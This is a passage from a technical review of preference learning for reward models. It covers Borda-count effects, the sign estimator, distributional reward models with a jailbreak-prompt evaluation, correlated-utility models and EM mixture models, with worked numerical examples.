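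Shirali and colleagues used answers from 5,101 people to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for the options among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. With uniform sampling, Borda count put the third option first, though no group ranked it first and "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Changing the Borda winner took a larger shift than in the previous example, a fifth of the sampling probability. The groups do disagree, but treating survey answers as rival responses is artificial, and the estimated rewards depend on an assumed choice model.

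Developers also don't choose pairs independently. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the fit under any sampling scheme. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a pair's true and predicted vote shares, weighted by how often the pair appears. The fit therefore prioritises matching the vote shares of frequent pairs over those of rare ones. In the earlier example, if annotators see *b* against *c* less than half as often as the other two pairs, the 90% win has too little weight to lift *b* over *a*, and the fit ranks *a* first.

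Sampling has no such effect when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because one set of rewards then fits every vote share. The model requires odds to multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds of *a* over *b* are 1.5 to 1 and those of *b* over *c* are 9 to 1, so the odds of *a* over *c* would have to be 13.5 to 1, but they are only 1.5 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the data source generates the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. A developer who makes good responses by editing bad ones breaks this independence, since each chosen response resembles its rejected partner. Shirali and colleagues show that the model also generally fails for a population in which each person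 follows a different Bradley–Terry model.

More data can't fix such a mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items in two cases. In the first, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, the choices were altered so that they no longer followed the model but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. As the sample grew from 128 comparisons to about 131,000, the learned rewards approached the best-fitting values in both cases. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second.

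The remaining premise, that the reward function is unrestricted, is false for any practical reward model. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, which compares every pair in the set equally often. But if only one person ranks each set, each pair gets a single vote, which is not enough to estimate a vote share. The network has to combine votes on similar responses to different prompts, and what it learns about one kind of response depends on how well the data cover it.

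Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as how tightly the training comparisons constrain reward differences among the responses a developer cares about. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for SHP, 74% for HH-RLHF and 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The last two datasets emphasise safety. SHP had much higher connectivity to the test data than either of them, despite smaller reward differences between responses. But four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

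Borda count is therefore an idealised description of how the standard loss combines conflicting votes. In practice, the ranking also depends on which pairs are compared and on the network's limits.

### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) accept that average utility can't be recovered in general. They look for a plausible assumption under which the ranking by average utility can be recovered from anonymous data.

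Suppose a list of numerical features describes each response, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with coefficients β that differ between people. The goal is to estimate the average β. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit points in the direction of a weighted average of β, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People who are nearly always sure have a low variance, so the fit gives their preferences less weight than those of people who often waver.

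Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they claim that people with extremely strong preferences have no influence on the fit. As the length of a person's β grows, their weight shrinks towards zero just as fast, so their total influence, which is the weight times β, levels off. If the features are independent and have a variance of 1, increasing the length of β from 1 to 10 roughly doubles a person's influence, whereas a true average would multiply it by ten.

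Their remedy changes only the loss. The sign estimator picks the reward function whose ordering agrees with the most recorded choices, regardless of the size of the reward differences. In the three-response example, the order *a*, *b*, *c* agrees with the majority in every pair, so the estimator puts *a* first.

The guarantee depends on Aouad and colleagues' assumption that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric, meaning that a deviation of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. The majority in each pair then always favours the response with the higher average utility, so no reward function can agree with more choices than the average utility does. The assumption covers the Gaussian mixed logit, the standard model of varied tastes in economics, in which β follows a normal distribution. The standard fit can still be wrong under symmetry. Suppose half the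 people have weights (2, −1) on two features and half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature shouldn't count, but the standard fit gives it a positive weight because it discounts the first group's stronger preferences.

Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for each response separately, but their proof needs the deviations to be symmetric for all responses jointly. For example, three equal groups could value *a* at −1, 0 and 1 and *b* at 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The utilities for each response are symmetric around an average of 0, yet two of the three groups prefer *b*. Even if everyone's utility for *a* rises by 0.1, which gives *a* the higher average, *b* still gets 51% of the vote under Bradley–Terry noise. The normal model satisfies the joint condition, so this gap doesn't affect the main application.

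A small group with intense preferences violates both forms of symmetry. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a case in which 70% of people value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −M, where M can be arbitrarily large. If M is 5, the average is −0.8, but the option wins 51% of the vote. The standard fit and the sign estimator both rank it higher, since with two responses both methods follow the majority. For the same reason, the sign estimator would still leave out the Pell Grant.

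With n comparisons, the error in the estimated direction of the average β shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Earlier methods for equally general populations converged more slowly as the number of features grew. The computation is harder than for the standard loss because small changes in the rewards usually leave the number of agreements unchanged, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training.

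The researchers tested the method on simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and gave its probability of preferring each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a β with 2,880 entries to each persona and treated these as the truth, without forcing them to be symmetric. With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard fit was 63° from the true average direction and the sign estimator was 41° from it. The standard fit ordered about 12% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' utilities twelvefold, these shares rose to 18% and 11%.

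They also tried expectation–maximisation (EM), which uses user-linked data to sort people into types. EM with two types beat the standard fit, but three or five types did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. The comparison tested how well each method recovered the population's average, which suits the sign estimator. The sign estimator doesn't tell a developer what a particular user prefers, but EM's types might help with that.

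### Choosing one policy for everybody

Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility as the target when a developer must give everyone the same policy, either because the system can't tell users apart or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Shirali and colleagues argue from the fact that rewards have no fixed zero point, so it can differ from person to person. A rule for combining people's rewards is well defined only if moving these zero points can't change how the rule ranks responses. Under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only such rules that combine the rewards for each response separately, which excludes maximising the reward of the worst-off group. They choose equal weights because unequal weights would need a special justification.

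Equal weights can still give people unequal influence. Each person's rewards are measured in units of the noise in their own answers, so someone who answers carefully counts for more in the average than someone with the same tastes who answers hastily. The argument also applies only when comparisons are the sole evidence; if a developer had other evidence about how well each group was doing, comparing groups' reward levels would make sense.

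Even when everyone's rewards are comparable, the option with the highest average reward may not be the obvious choice. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but Borda count narrowly favours the medium length, a result they call the promotion of mediocrity. However, a long summary is worth nothing to two of the three groups, and a developer could reasonably prefer the medium one, which everybody values a little.

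A developer who does want the average needs to know something about who gave which answers. Let Δ be a person's reward difference between two responses, Δ̄ its average over people and V its variance between people. The share of votes is approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO keeps only the first term, as if V were zero. In the case where 70% value an option at 1 and 30% at −5, the first term predicts a vote share of 31%. Adding the second gives 62%, and the true share is 51%. The corrected formula is closer, but it overshoots, and the approximation has a further weakness. When V is greater than 4, the predicted share falls as Δ̄ rises through zero, so one vote share can match several averages.

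Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises a sum of losses over separate data points, can recover V from anonymous data. Their correction needs only a small amount of user-linked data, in which each comparison is paired with another labelled by the same person. In their experiments, giving the second term more weight made the correction more effective.

An exact method exists when the data are much richer, with every type of user labelling every comparison. Shirali and colleagues give a loss for direct methods such as DPO that converges to the policy with the best average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no loss with the same guarantee can use the comparisons on which types disagree. A developer can use every comparison by fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the models, but must then train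 and store all of them.

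## Predicting a distribution of utility for each response

Distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a marginal distribution of utility for each response, which doesn't show whether the people who like one response also like another. But every comparison involves two responses, so the method needs an assumption about how their utilities are related, and this assumption is its weakest point.

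### The normal form

The simpler version assumes that each response's utility follows a normal distribution. The network has two outputs for each response. The first is the mean μ, and the second, after a function that keeps it positive, is the standard deviation σ. If the utilities of *a* and *b* are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². The probability that the difference is above zero is

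P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. When a person picks *a*, the loss is −log P(a over b). The formula comes from a model of choice that Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

Suppose *a* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while *b* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is √5, or 2.24, so the predicted probability that the person picks *a* is Φ(1/2.24), or 0.67. The loss is 0.40 if they pick *a* and 1.12 if they pick *b*. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the same means would give a probability of 0.92. The model can therefore account for a close vote with similar means or with wide distributions.

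The symmetry of the normal distribution leads to errors when a minority has strong preferences. With the utilities invented earlier for the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, and leaving it out has a utility of 0 for every student. Given these correct values, the formula predicts that 61% of students would pick the answer that mentions the grant, but only 20% do. To match that figure, the model has to place the mean for mentioning the grant 0.84 standard deviations below zero, so it still ranks leaving the grant out first. A mean of −0.84 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −8.4 with a standard deviation of 10 fit equally well.

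### The categorical form

The second version doesn't assume a bell curve. The network has ten outputs, which it converts into probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of picking *a* adds up every combination in which *a* has the higher value, plus half of the ties:

P(a over b) = Σ_i Σ_j p(u_i | a) · p(u_j | b) · w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if u_i > u_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded pick.

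In a small example, utility can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Response *a* divides opinion, with a probability of 0.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 1. Response *b* is middling, with 0.1 at 0, 0.8 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. A tie counts as half a win. If *a* has utility 1, it beats *b* with probability 0.9 and ties otherwise, which contributes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If *a* has utility 0, it can only tie, with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The predicted probability that *a* is preferred to *b* is therefore 0.59.

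This form can represent the Pell Grant population. It can put 80% of the utility distribution for the response that mentions the grant just below the utility of the response that omits it, and the other 20% above, which predicts the vote correctly. But the prediction is the same however far above the 20% lies, so the strength of the minority's preference remains unknown.

To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading probability over more values. Some of the spread that the categorical form predicts may therefore come from the bonus rather than the comparisons.

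### Measuring the effect of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the amount of hidden context in a dataset with a version of r², a standard measure of how well a regression explains its data:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

Here Var[μ(a)] is the variance of mean utility across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance of utility for a single response. Their sum is the total variance of utility, so r² is the share that the visible text explains, and 1 − r² is the share that the model attributes to hidden context.

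The true r² can be calculated exactly for the simulation in the previous section, where the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. The mean utilities have a variance of 0.083. People disagree only about numbers from 0.8 upwards, where the utility of *a* is either 2*a* or 0 and so has a variance of *a*². Averaged over all responses, this variance is 0.163, so r² is 0.083/(0.083 + 0.163), or 0.34. Hidden context accounts for two-thirds of the total variance even though it affects only a fifth of the responses. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained both forms on this simulation, the models correctly predicted wide distributions for the numbers above 0.8.

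r² is harder to interpret on chatbot data because, as with ordinary rewards, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the means for one prompt and subtracting 5 from the means for another changes no predictions, but it increases Var[μ(a)] and so raises r². The measure therefore depends partly on where the network happens to place unrelated prompts on its scale. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, however, affects neither the predictions nor r².

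### A low quantile as a cautious score

A developer can rank responses by a low quantile of their utility distributions instead of the mean. The 0.01-quantile is the utility that a response exceeds in 99% of hidden contexts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is μ − 2.33σ. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores −1.49, so it ranks below one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.16.

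Ranking responses by their 0.01-quantile makes sense when a low utility means that a response is dangerous, but it doesn't help a minority with a strong need. Mentioning the Pell Grant has a 0.01-quantile of −1, because it mildly annoys the high-income students, while leaving it out has a 0.01-quantile of 0. A model that ranked answers this way would leave the grant out even if it knew the true distributions.

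### Helpfulness and harmlessness as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both forms on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard was meant to be the hidden context, but models could infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests and most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a randomly chosen half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, it agreed with the rater 63% of the time.

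The researchers then fine-tuned versions of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. In the normal form, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the mixture, but a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret an r² of 0.53, because the normal form gave that value for the mixture and the categorical form gave it for harmlessness labels alone.

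A second test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Model | Training labels | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
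|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | Reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal form | Combined | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal form | Combined | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical form | Combined | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical form | Combined | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

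The categorical form with the low quantile did best, preferring the harmful response in 13.4% of pairs (25), compared with 25.1% (47) for the standard model. Its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower, but the categorical form was no more accurate when it used the mean, so the low quantile didn't cause the loss. Ranked by their means, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from the low quantile. In one example, the harmful response had a higher mean than the safe one but also a wider distribution, because it was good by one standard and bad by the other.

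The normal form improved much less, with nine pairs fewer than the standard model. The relabelling also made the problem worse than in the original data. There, the prompt would have revealed much of the context, so the benefit would probably be smaller. But a prompt can't reveal some hidden context, such as how each annotator interpreted a vague instruction. The experiment tested only reward models, and the researchers inferred from the scores how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

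### The independence assumption

Both losses treat the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws, as if different people judged *a* and *b*. But the same person judges both responses, and may dislike both for the same reason.

In the simulation, the responses 0.9 and 0.95 have utilities of 1.8 and 1.9 for half the people, and both have a utility of 0 for the other half. The first half always pick 0.95 and the second half choose at random, so 0.95 wins 75% of the time.

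Now suppose a model has learned both marginal distributions perfectly and combines them as independent draws. It treats four cases as equally likely.

| Utility of 0.95 | Utility of 0.9 | Chance that 0.95 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.625, not 0.75. The model gives half the probability to the second and third cases, which never occur in the population. The normal form does worse, predicting 0.515 even with the correct means and standard deviations.

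Training chooses the distributions that best predict the observed choices, even if they differ from the true ones. If the model gave both responses the same probability *p* of a high utility, it would predict a win rate of (1 + p²)/2 for response 0.95. To match the true rate of 75%, *p* would have to be 0.71 instead of the correct 0.5. But then the model would also predict that response 0.95 beats response 0.5 in 71% of comparisons, when the true rate is 50%. The fit has to compromise between such errors, and the resulting distributions are not guaranteed to be close to the true marginals.

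The simulation hardly tests this problem, because both responses are 0.8 or above in only 4% of pairs. In every other pair, at least one response has the same utility for everybody. A constant is independent of any other variable, so the true marginals predict those votes correctly.

In chatbot data, two answers to the same prompt often share the feature that people disagree about. For example, two answers might both mention the Pell Grant, with one slightly clearer than the other. High-income students value the less clear answer at −1 and the clearer one at −0.5, while low-income students value them at 10 and 11. Everybody picks the clearer answer, but a model that predicted the true distribution of utility for each answer and treated the two as independent would predict that only 84% do. The model can get closer to 100% by making both distributions narrower, and if most comparisons were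 like this one, it could miss the disagreement over the grant entirely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method estimates each response's distribution accurately. Part of the answer follows from the loss. If utilities are independent between responses and the chosen form can represent the true marginals, those marginals predict every vote share correctly, so no other distributions can fit better, though others may fit just as well. Stretching everyone's utility scale, evenly or unevenly, doesn't change which of two utilities is higher, so it leaves the votes unchanged. It can change r² and the order of the means, but not the order of the low quantiles, so the cautious ranking is less arbitrary than the other quantities a developer might compute from the model.

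### Allowing for correlation

If ρ is the correlation between the utilities of *a* and *b*, the variance of their difference is

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b).

Zhang and colleagues, whose causes of annotator disagreement were tabulated earlier, use this expression in their version of the normal form. During training they set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned on separate data. They also trained on graded answers, counting a utility difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference.

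They tested how well each model could tell strongly contested pairs from those on which annotators agreed. Their measure is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The independent normal form scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, while the new version scored 0.62 and 0.58. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The best score on HelpSteer2, 0.65, came from a categorical model trained directly on its five-point ratings, which suggests that ratings contain information about spread that comparisons lack.

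The new version also predicted individual preferences more accurately than the independent one, at 66% against 53% on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues changed the correlation and the labels at the same time, so the independence assumption may not explain the whole gap. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the independent normal form predicted helpfulness labels as well as a standard model did.

A tie is also an imperfect sign of correlation. Annotators may call a tie because the two responses affect them in the same way, or because they have no strong opinion about either. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that pairwise choices don't generally determine a unique set of variances and covariances, because these affect the prediction only through the variance of the difference between the two utilities. That variance is 2 if the utilities are independent and each has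 a variance of 1, but it is also 2 if each has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 9. People disagree far more about each response in the second case, but the comparison doesn't show it.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a stronger result, assuming that the utilities of all the responses follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations show which tastes go together. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise vote shares, even after fixing the zero and unit of utility. If all the means are equal, for example, every vote is an even split whatever the correlations are. Under the same assumption, people's choices of the best of three responses determine all the means and correlations, up to the choice of zero and unit.

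### What the spread stands for in later models

Later reward models also predict distributions, but their spread doesn't always represent differences between people. *RewardUQ* explains this by looking at which part of a model is random. The Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as fixed and the choice between responses as random, so all the noise is in the choice, and any uncertainty about the reward comes from missing data. If the reward itself is random, its spread can represent either noise or differences in taste.

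*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the normal formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation from an ensemble of reward models, so the spread reflects missing data. It adds a bonus where the ensemble disagrees to encourage the policy to explore those situations. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which trains a system to suggest queries to chatbot users, instead subtracts the standard deviation from the reward. It attributes the spread to variability in users' preferences but treats it as noise, so a suggestion that appeals strongly to some users and not to others would lose reward.

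*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of uncertainty intended to cover both noise and missing data. Each reward follows a normal distribution, and the probability that one response is preferred to the other is the logistic function of their reward difference, averaged over its possible values. This again assumes that the two rewards are independent. When the researchers reversed some of the training labels to test the response to noise, uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat in the style of the training data.

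However, Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation as their measure of uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Two responses with identical distributions have an overlap of 1, however narrow those distributions are. If two responses have the same mean but one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, their overlap is only 0.44. An unusually divisive answer among many ordinary ones of similar quality could therefore count as the least uncertain, so the overlap measures disagreement between people poorly.

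The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is closer to the categorical form. It predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and again treats the two ratings in a comparison as independent. The paper interprets the spread of these probabilities as both the model's lack of confidence and disagreement among annotators, so a wide spread may reflect missing data or differences between people.

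The ordinal model also counts ties as no win for either side, so it can learn a spread of ratings even when people agree. Suppose everybody thinks two responses deserve a 3 out of 5 and chooses between them at random. If the model assigns both a 3 with certainty, it predicts that neither can win, and the loss is infinite. The loss is lower if the model keeps one response at 3 and gives the other an even chance of a 1 or a 5, because it then correctly predicts that each wins half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting ties equally. The ordinal paper adds a training step that uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor the ratings to an absolute standard of quality.

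Two other models also avoid assuming a bell curve. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates several quantiles of a response's reward and uses them for cautious training. Quantile regression fits the scatter in its training scores, so the spread combines differences between people with noise. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a neural network to assign a relative probability to each possible reward, so the resulting curve can take any shape. It presents the curve as a way to capture complex distributions of human preferences, so the spread is meant to represent differences between people.

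*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) again uses a normal distribution to model disagreement between people. It trains on the share of annotators who preferred each response. A Bradley–Terry model can express an even split only as a small difference in reward. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accepts that interpretation and treats agreement among annotators as a sign of preference strength, whereas Fang and colleagues aim to represent the split as variance.

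To fix the zero and unit of utility, they add two "anchor" labels that record whether a response's utility reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% place it above 0 and 50% still place it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

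These equations don't involve comparisons, so we could estimate each normal marginal from a sample of people's anchor labels even if tastes for different responses were correlated. But people would have to apply the thresholds in the same way, and the comparison part of the training loss, which still assumes independence, could bias the estimates. In their experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues took a single quality score for each response from another reward model or a language model judge. They then made the anchor labels by comparing that score with the two thresholds. Such labels can set a scale, but they contain no information about how many people would place the response above each threshold.

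When Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref with labels from one of the judges, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the normal form without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Some of this gain may come from information about quality in the judge's labels. On a second benchmark of human preferences, the same model scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. In a simulation, the anchors allowed the model to recover both the mean and the variance of each response's utility. But the benchmarks on real data measure only how well a model predicts which of two responses is better, so they don't test whether its predicted spread matches the range of people's opinions.

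## Sorting users into types with mixture models

A mixture model sorts users into types, each with its own reward function. Unlike a utility distribution, it can therefore indicate which students want to read about the Pell Grant. The data must record which user gave each answer, because the model identifies a type by answers that tend to come from the same people.

### The mixture of Bradley–Terry models

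Suppose there are K types. A share η_k of users belong to type k, which has the reward function r_k. Within a type, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of all the choices that user *i* made is

P_i = Σ_k η_k · L_ik, where L_ik = Π_j σ(r_k(chosen_j) − r_k(rejected_j)).

L_ik is the probability of the user's choices if the user belongs to type k. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, because the model treats them as independent given the type. The sum averages over types because the user's type is not recorded. Fitting the model means finding the shares and reward functions that make all users' choices most probable.

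A Bradley–Terry reward is measured in units of noise, so everyone in a type has the same consistency as well as the same tastes. If two students both like short answers but one chooses carefully and the other hastily, they have different reward functions in this model and could end up in different types.

### Expectation–maximisation

A developer who knew each user's type could use the standard loss to fit a separate reward function for each type. Given the reward functions instead, the developer could use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each user is to belong to each type. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two steps.

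The E-step computes the probability that user *i* belongs to type k:

γ_ik = η_k L_ik / Σ_l η_l L_il.

If two types are equally common and a user gives an answer that has probability 0.8 under type 1 and 0.4 under type 2, the odds that the user is type 1 rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. Each further answer of this kind doubles the odds, so the probability is 0.89 after three answers and 0.98 after six. The opposite answer has probability 0.2 under type 1 and 0.6 under type 2, so it cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Rare types need more evidence, so if only one user in ten belonged to type 1, three answers favouring it would raise its probability to only 0.47.

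The M-step sets the new share η_k to the average of γ_ik over all users and chooses the new r_k to minimise the standard loss, with user *i*'s comparisons weighted by γ_ik. The algorithm repeats the E-step and M-step until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose four users each compare ten pairs of short and long answers, and pick the short one 9, 8, 3 and 2 times. The initial guess is that the two types are equally common, and that type 1 picks the short answer 60% of the time and type 2 picks it 40% of the time. The E-step gives the four users probabilities of 0.96, 0.92, 0.16 and 0.08 of belonging to type 1. The M-step then moves the two rates to 78% and 28%. In the next round, each user belongs to one type with probability above 0.99, and the rates settle close to 85% and 25%, the averages for the first two users and the last two.

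This is the soft form of EM. The hard form assigns each user entirely to the type that best fits their choices, then fits each reward function to the users assigned to its type. In the example, it reaches 85% and 25% in one round. It also takes less compute, because each comparison trains only one model.

However, the hard form can find types where none exist. If many identical users each choose between short and long answers ten times by tossing a coin, hard EM with two types puts those with more short picks in one type and those with more long picks in the other. The estimated rate of picking the short answer is then 62% for one type and 38% for the other. With enough users, the best soft fit would give both types a rate of 50%, because a single rate explains the spread of results.

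Both forms depend on the initial guess. If both types in the four-user example start with a rate of 50%, every user is equally likely to belong to either. Both rates then move to 55%, the overall average, and the types never separate. Less extreme starting points can lead to a local optimum, a fit that is worse than the best one but that no small change improves. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit, but this takes a lot of compute when each run trains several language models.

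### Clustering before fitting

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, needed no initial guess about the reward functions because they sorted users first. Their users compare random pairs from a shared list of items, such as a shop's products. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two users of the same type may have few or none in common. Wu and colleagues therefore reduced each user's record to one number per item, which is how often the user preferred the item minus how often they rejected it. They proved that for m items this shrinks the noise by a factor of about √m, or tenfold for 100 items, while keeping the types about as far apart.

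Their algorithm then groups users with similar records and fits one Bradley–Terry model to each group. Putting a few users in the wrong group has little effect on the fit. If the numbers of users and items are similar, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows only with the square of the number of types and with powers of the logarithm of the number of items.

The guarantee is less useful at realistic sizes. For 1,000 users of two types and 1,000 items, the theorem's constants require each user to compare about 337,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to ensure that the algorithm misplaces at most about 14% of each type. Algorithms usually do much better than such bounds guarantee. A bigger obstacle for chatbots is that the method needs people to compare the same items, and two chatbot users seldom see the same response. The theorem also assumes that the types are equally large and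 that their number is known.

### Mixtures for language models

Later work instead sorts users by how well each type's model predicts their choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used hard EM to fit two reward models built on the language model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators in two groups of 30, with different instructions for each group about what to prefer. After the fourth round, EM had placed every annotator in the correct group, and the results were similar on three datasets.

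This was an easy test because everyone in a group had the same instructions, the groups were the same size, and the researchers set K to the true number of groups. They did vary the group sizes when they trained a single reward model. As the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, and its accuracy on the majority's rose from 67% to 72%. A mixture model is meant to prevent this drop in accuracy for the minority, but the researchers didn't test clustering on unequal groups.

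Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, tested clustering on real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five people who had labelled the most. Their method also assigns each person to the best-fitting type, but the types share most of their parameters. A network trained on everyone's comparisons turns each summary into a list of features, and each type has its own weights for those features. A type with little data can therefore benefit from features learned from other users' comparisons.

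With two types and the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, clustering predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model (p < 0.006). Fitting separate weights for each person also did significantly better than the single model. However, five people are too few to show that annotators fall into types, and each person provided thousands of comparisons, so there was little need to pool their data.

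Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used more annotators from the same dataset. They trained a reward model together with an embedding, a list of 16 numbers representing a person's preferences, for each of 21 annotators. They then split the annotators into two groups with similar embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

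Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary, and the evidence for their groups is weak. All three models were barely better than guessing, and the paper gives no significance test and doesn't break down the single model's accuracy by group. The similarities between people also changed with the length of the embeddings. With eight numbers per person, the strongest similarities the paper lists are between 0.75 and 0.80, but with 16 they are between 0.41 and 0.45 and involve different pairs of people.

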